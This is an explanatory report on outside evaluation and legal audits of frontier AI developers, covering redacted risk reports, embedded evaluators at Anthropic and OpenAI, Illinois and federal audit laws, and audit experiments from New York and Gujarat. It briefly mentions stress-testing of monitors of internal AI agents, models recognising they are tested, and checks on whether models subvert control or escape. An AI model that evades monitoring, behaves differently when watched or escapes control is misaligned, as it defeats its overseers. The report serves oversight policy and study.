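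Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what private access can reveal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

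METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

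Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would interest its rivals. But readers needed the evidence because the estimate depended heavily on judgment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined measure of capabilities were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4, and across other reasonable choices it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers can dispute METR's choice of benchmark data, but they can't tell whether the redacted evidence justified a conclusion nearer to 2 than to 1.4.

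Developers have withheld less in other cases. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in March 2026, Anthropic gave it five passages that had been redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* approved which non-public information it disclosed. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

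Older evaluation reports rarely included even this much. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for process integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on integrity. A zero doesn't imply that anything improper happened, but without this information readers couldn't check for conflicts of interest.

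Evaluators also have limited time. In March and October 2026, METR published reports on separate three-week exercises to stress-test the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. A METR employee did the first, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the second. They found new weaknesses both times, but three weeks is much too short to show that few remain.

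Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model may do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model does not cover. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the first two reasons don't depend on who does the testing.

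The evidence that dependence has made METR lenient is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published an updated review alongside the original, expecting Anthropic to change its report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR more access since May, so the earlier criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

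These cases cannot show whether METR softened a sentence or avoided a subject to keep the relationship going. The company also wanted a reputation for openness, and both sides considered the risks low. A finding that would force a developer to delay a valuable product would be a harder test.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

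Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

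A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
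| Access | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the developer can redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
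| Can the evaluator explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes, in its November assessment | Yes | Yes |

METR began its November assessment in August, before the new arrangement, so the heavy redactions in it may not be typical of later assessments.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same conclusion but welcomed the programme because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors were credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

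OpenAI's terms give it several ways to influence what the public learns. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay is sensible if it gives the company time to fix a weakness that an attacker could use, but people may then rely on a model for longer before they hear of a problem.

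Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a misunderstood remark from becoming a finding. It also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no document supports it, although Apollo can tell readers that the company refused to confirm something.

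The ban on publishing results about internal models could be more serious for Transluce's work, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. OpenAI has partly addressed this by sending the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee can press OpenAI's managers to act, but outsiders still won't see the complete findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the public gets a redacted report and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one.

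Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model using rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and it has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to please that company, though Goodfire chose to stay separate despite the price.

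Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can meet the financial part of this standard by refusing payment. The operational part is harder to meet when the evaluator works in the developer's building, on the developer's equipment, with access the developer can withdraw.

### The same evaluator in both companies

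METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If different evaluators examined the two companies and one company got a worse report, readers couldn't tell whether that company was less careful or its evaluator was stricter. METR can apply the same standard to both, much as the AI Safety Index panel does, but with access to evidence the panel never sees.

However, any blind spot in METR's methods may affect both assessments. Suppose each company has a serious flaw, and an evaluator's methods have a one-in-five chance of missing it. If two evaluators with unrelated methods examine one company each, the chance that both flaws are missed is 4%. If a single evaluator examines both companies, and its methods either catch both flaws or miss both, the chance is 20%. The average number of missed flaws is the same either way. But with one evaluator, both companies and everyone who relies on its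 reports are more likely to be wrong about the same thing.

A second evaluator would reduce this danger only if it examined the same question. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas that included autonomy on long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Its embedded assessors also cover different subjects. Dividing the work covers more risks but gives evaluators few chances to contradict each other. That may be why published cases of two outside evaluators disagreeing on the same question about one model are hard to find. Without such cases, nobody can estimate how closely evaluators' errors are correlated.

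The nearest equivalents involve the developers. METR and Anthropic read much of the same evidence about the July models and disagreed about the early warning threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". Rivals have a stake in each other's results, but less reason than a small nonprofit to fear losing access.

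### Shared offices and a shared standard

Some staff at the evaluator METR also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, according to a METR disclosure quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR works from a research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

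The last objection is the strongest, because Anthropic's promise of access is voluntary. Social ties are weaker evidence, because people who understand these models are likely to know one another in a field this small, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic despite the ties. A fair test would compare whether evaluators with closer ties reach milder conclusions from the same evidence, which again requires two evaluators to examine the same question.

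Evaluators also work with one another, as they did on Brundage and colleagues' paper, and with developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI included testing the company's methods for preventing scheming. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. Its experience should help it know where to look, but could also make it slower to question assumptions it shares with OpenAI's researchers.

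Some evaluators have begun to agree on the conditions they need. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare their access and publication rights. A common minimum would also make it harder for a developer to find an evaluator who would accept worse terms. Evaluators could insist on the same rights and still use different test methods to look for different problems. But a standard only helps if evaluators turn down work that falls short of it, which is hard when the alternative is no access at all.

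### Why a few evaluators may be better than many

The simplest argument for having few evaluators is that the work needs rare skills. Someone who runs a standard test badly may underestimate a model and give false comfort. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, believes expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues suggest evaluators could form consortia when no single organisation has all the skills it needs. A consortium spreads expertise further, but its members would still produce only one verdict.

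Security is another reason to limit the number of evaluators. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they use a codename for it. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If each evaluator had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two evaluators and 18% with ten, so security is a much stronger argument against having ten evaluators than against having two.

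Secrecy also has a cost for accuracy. The fewer colleagues who can see the evidence, the fewer who can catch a mistake before publication.

Common methods make results easier to compare over time. METR has estimated the length of tasks that each of many models can complete, including several generations of Claude, and OpenAI included the same measure in its outside tests of GPT-5. If every evaluator used a different measure, readers would struggle to tell whether a higher score reflected a more capable model or an easier test. But a shared measure is also subject to Goodhart's law, so it tends to become less reliable once developers aim for it, and a flaw in it would distort the whole series of results.

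Two evaluators could use the same measure and still interpret the results separately. METR's assessment of Anthropic would have been a good case for this, because the choice of which models to include changed the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic could have shown the same evidence to a second team under the same confidentiality rules and let both teams publish a figure. Readers still would not have seen the redacted evidence, but they would have learned whether the second team drew the same conclusion from it.

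## Laws that require outside audits of AI developers

Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to let them in. Illinois has passed a law that, from 2028, will take away the choice to refuse, and a bill in Congress would go further. Neither has produced an audit yet, so the best evidence comes from a narrower law that New York City has applied to hiring software since July 2023.

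### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year the employer must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its *impact ratio*. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if its ratios are very low.

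For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. The law applies only if the tool carries enough weight in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself, so two employers with identical software can reach different answers. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignored the law, so the study couldn't determine how many employers without one were breaking it.

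Employers also had a reason to hide a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers posted favourable audits and withheld the rest. That would mislead readers in the same way as rating shopping, even if each employer hired only one auditor.

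Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while 96% of the ratios in the audits the students had gathered were above 0.8. These figures can both be true because a full audit reports up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. Many employers also published unflattering results, so withholding can't have been universal.

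Only 11 auditors produced these audits, and three of them wrote 56% of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these duplicates, and nearly all concerned tools from one vendor, HireVue. This may be legal, since an auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. But someone who reads four such reports may be seeing the same evidence four times, and may learn little about how any one employer uses the tool.

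Some audits contained hardly any evidence. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In one, the auditor generated the scores at random, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose that another 20 applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case assumption for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

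Few of these faults broke the law. The law allowed box-ticking, because an employer could follow every rule and still publish an audit that gave applicants almost no information about discrimination.

The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city's complaints line also misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The law was still in force when Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed it in August.

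### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The audit rule covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These thresholds give developers much less room to exempt themselves than New York employers have.

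Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, the risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or other crimes unsupervised, or escapes its developer's control. The developer must follow the framework and hire a third party every year to check that it has met these duties.

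Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer or would earn a bonus for a good report, but they don't address an auditor's hope of winning next year's contract or limit how much of its income may come from one developer.

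Auditors will see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for material that a rival or a hostile government would want to steal, but they also make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding months later, or for anyone else to check a favourable one.

The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, describe any important departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. This improves on the voluntary evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so they may have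 to judge a disputed redaction without seeing the text that was removed.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, and 0.006% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. For the largest developers, an embarrassing published report may matter more than the fine.

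California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The trade groups argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

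The NYU center replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to enter the field. New York City's experience supports both sides. Auditors appeared once employers had to hire them, but many of the audits were poor, even though the city's law required little more than dividing one percentage by another.

### Following a framework and having a good one

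An auditor can ask whether a developer did what its framework promised (*compliance*) or whether the framework would keep the risk low enough (*adequacy*). Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. A compliance auditor checks that the developer ran the test and acted on the score. If a model that scores 60% is already dangerous, the developer can pass every compliance audit while releasing dangerous models.

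Illinois requires a compliance audit. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but lets the developer decide most of what it promises on each. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to monthly tests but runs only ten in a year must explain the failure publicly and may have to pay a penalty, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing and runs two has probably complied. The NYU center points out that several developers' frameworks already use phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company cannot violate.

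A developer can also weaken its framework between audits. Anthropic, for example, replaced its promise to pause development with a promise to consider pausing. Under the Illinois law, it would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would have checked whether it kept the weaker promise.

Still, compliance audits have the advantage that two competent auditors who see the same records should agree on whether a company ran a test in March. Such an audit would have caught xAI when it promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Judging adequacy, by contrast, means forecasting disasters that mostly have not happened, and experts dispute both the forecasts and the tests behind them. If few people are competent to make that judgment, a law that requires it everywhere may mainly produce confident reports with little basis.

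The NYU center considers the Illinois audit modest for this reason, and would like other states to define what an adequate framework is. A definition makes vague promises less useful, but it also gives every developer the same list to study, so any mistake in the list affects all of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal, H.R. 9925, would require both kinds of audit. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with four other sponsors. It grew out of a June draft that would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

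The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) now sorts developers by size instead of naming companies, and it subjects the largest to an additional examination by an IVO. The table compares the Act's two examinations with the Illinois audit. All three apply only to developers that have passed a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
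|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Main question | Did it meet the law's requirements and follow its framework? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
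| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| What officials receive | Redacted report | Redacted report, plus an unredacted copy for the official in charge | Full report |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge and would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so even the compliance audit would not rest entirely on rules that developers had written for themselves.

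The IVO would have a legal right to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and a developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any weaknesses, and the IVO would have a week to judge whether the plan was good enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

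Today's evaluators have none of these powers. The assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can't publish results about such models. The public would still see only a redacted report, but officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they considered too broad.

Under the standard, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so an IVO's verdict would depend heavily on its own judgment, and a lenient verdict would be hard to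 prove wrong.

### Hiring an IVO

Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have a financial reason to keep standards low, because the developers they certify would typically choose and pay them. The bill bars compliance auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but it has no such ban for IVOs. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, but the bill leaves the details of IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to later regulations.

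Because the full report goes straight to the government, a developer could not hide a bad assessment the way a bank could refuse a preliminary mortgage rating. But before signing a contract, the developer could still ask several IVOs how they would assess it and hire the most lenient. It could also replace a strict IVO at the end of a contract, and the bill does not require it to explain why.

Regulators could hold IVOs to the SEC's 10% limit on revenue from one client. If all its clients pay the same amount, an IVO needs at least 11 to meet that limit from fees alone. But one of the bill's sponsors says the bill covers only a "handful of companies", and an IVO with fewer than 11 clients would need other income. The table assumes each developer pays $10 million a year.

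| Developers the IVO assesses | Each one's share of revenue with no other income | Other income needed to get every share below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | More than $90 million |
| 2 | 50% | More than $80 million |
| 5 | 20% | More than $50 million |
| 11 | 9.1% | None |

Competition makes the problem worse. If one IVO assessed six developers, it would need more than $40 million from other sources. If three IVOs assessed two developers each, every IVO would need more than $80 million. A global accounting or consulting firm could meet the limit easily, but it may earn far more from helping businesses adopt AI than from assessing developers. A small specialist would have fewer commercial ties but could not meet the limit.

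### Rewards for conformity

The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that an IVO caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

There is a practical case for limiting the liability of independent verification organizations (IVOs). METR's recent funding commitments of about $71 million would cover only 7% of the smallest property loss that counts as a catastrophe, so few specialists could risk being liable for one. IVOs might also refuse the work, as credit rating agencies did when they withheld their ratings from official documents after Dodd-Frank increased their liability.

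The immunity could also push IVOs toward using the same tests. An IVO that meets its obligations under the act and follows all the official regulations, guidelines and recommendations can't be guilty of willful misconduct. Suppose an IVO believes that an officially recommended test has become useless. It is completely safe from suit if it uses the test anyway, but it loses that guarantee if it substitutes a better one. The legal risk of switching is small, because an honest disagreement over methods is far from willful misconduct, but a cautious lawyer would still advise using the official test. If every IVO took that advice, they could all miss the same danger, even without copying one another.

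The licensing rules, by contrast, discourage herding. Each applicant must propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out not to have had acceptable safeguards. An IVO that copied the others' mistake could therefore lose its business. It could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make the fix.

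That defence rewards an IVO for speaking up, but it might also encourage IVOs to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations. Developers would find it hard to tell which items mattered. If all the IVOs had made the same error, revoking their licences would also be difficult, because the largest developers would have nobody left to assess them. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all kept their official status after the mortgage crash, although they had made the same kind of mistake.

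A less prominent provision could do more against shared errors. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a second IVO did the assessment without seeing the first one's conclusions, researchers would finally have two outside judgments on the same question about the same developer. The bill doesn't require a different IVO for the second assessment or specify how often the Under Secretary should order one.

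The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the IVO market, covering the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, their independence from the industry and the barriers to new ones. These reports could reveal early that too few IVOs were serving too few clients. The bill doesn't require the office to study how often assessments prove wrong or IVOs disagree, which would be better evidence of whether adding more IVOs was helping.

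### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and takes no donations from corporations, welcomed the bill. It argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can take away their licences. Credit ratings give some reason to doubt that competition will help, since ratings by Moody's and S&P seem to have become less informative as Fitch gained market share. But those agencies faced no rule that would take away their licence for a bad rating. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses early, because the emergency powers apply only when a catastrophe is imminent.

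*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a single national standard as one of the bill's main benefits. OpenAI also supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer may sincerely want outside checks and also prefer one set of federal rules to many different state rules.

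The federal bill would bar states from enforcing new audit duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, which would probably displace the Illinois audits. Some developers might then face no audits at all. For example, a company with revenue of $600 million last year and AI spending of $800 million over three years would fall under the Illinois rule but not the federal one. To avoid duplication, Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict.

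Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight would begin too late. Financial auditors rely on records a company made at the time of each transaction, and Germer argues that the bill provides for neither such records nor truly independent verification. Without them, an auditor may have to rely on the developer's later account of why it released a model. Some safety advocates had already found the June draft too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

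The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor.

### Certificates that help in court

Some states have considered voluntary certification that carries a legal benefit. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Connecticut enacted a law in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a company certified by one of them would have an advantage in court, though not complete protection from liability.

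California's SB 813 would have offered a bigger reward, protection from some lawsuits, to developers that met standards set by a private body the attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in the 2026 session, but the institute expects similar proposals to return. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

Such a reward can persuade companies to accept scrutiny they would otherwise refuse. It also makes the certificate valuable even if it shows nothing about safety, much as a AAA rating was valuable to a bank that wanted to hold less capital. Even with Connecticut's limit of five IVOs, companies could shop around for a certificate if they can keep refusals private. If each IVO is right two times in three and errs independently, a company with inadequate safeguards would have an 87% chance of getting at least one certificate by applying to all five. Connecticut's weaker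 reward limits the damage because a court can still decide that the certificate was undeserved, whereas a full shield might deny an injured person the chance to seek that ruling.

The European Union has put outside evaluation into a voluntary code. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the laws that mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

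Signatories can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, since a bad evaluation may be worse than none. But the developer runs the search, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to set high requirements for evaluators.

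## The Gujarat audit experiment and proposals to change who pays

Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would both let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much that arrangement can distort reports, and what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent technicians repeat the auditors' measurements to count how many were false.

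### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996. Every year, each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

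Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that hired their own auditors during the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

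- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

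Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

### False readings and actual pollution

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The repeated readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the repeated readings fell in that range. A plant that narrowly passes attracts little attention, and an auditor spends nothing to invent such a reading.

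Across all pollutants, these auditors reported readings within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new system, the gap fell by 81%, to about 5 points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

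About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollution did not clearly change. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants", which obscures the difference between the two.

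The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reports. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The average fall in pollution therefore depends heavily on a few plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

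### Which part made the difference

The trial tested the four parts as a package because there were too few plants to test each separately. The 81% figure comes from the end of the second year, when the bonuses were in force, so it can't be attributed to random assignment or central payment alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay, checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher pay and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Checks alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

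The bonuses probably had some effect of their own. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Plants that hired their own auditors showed no such jump. But all auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed.

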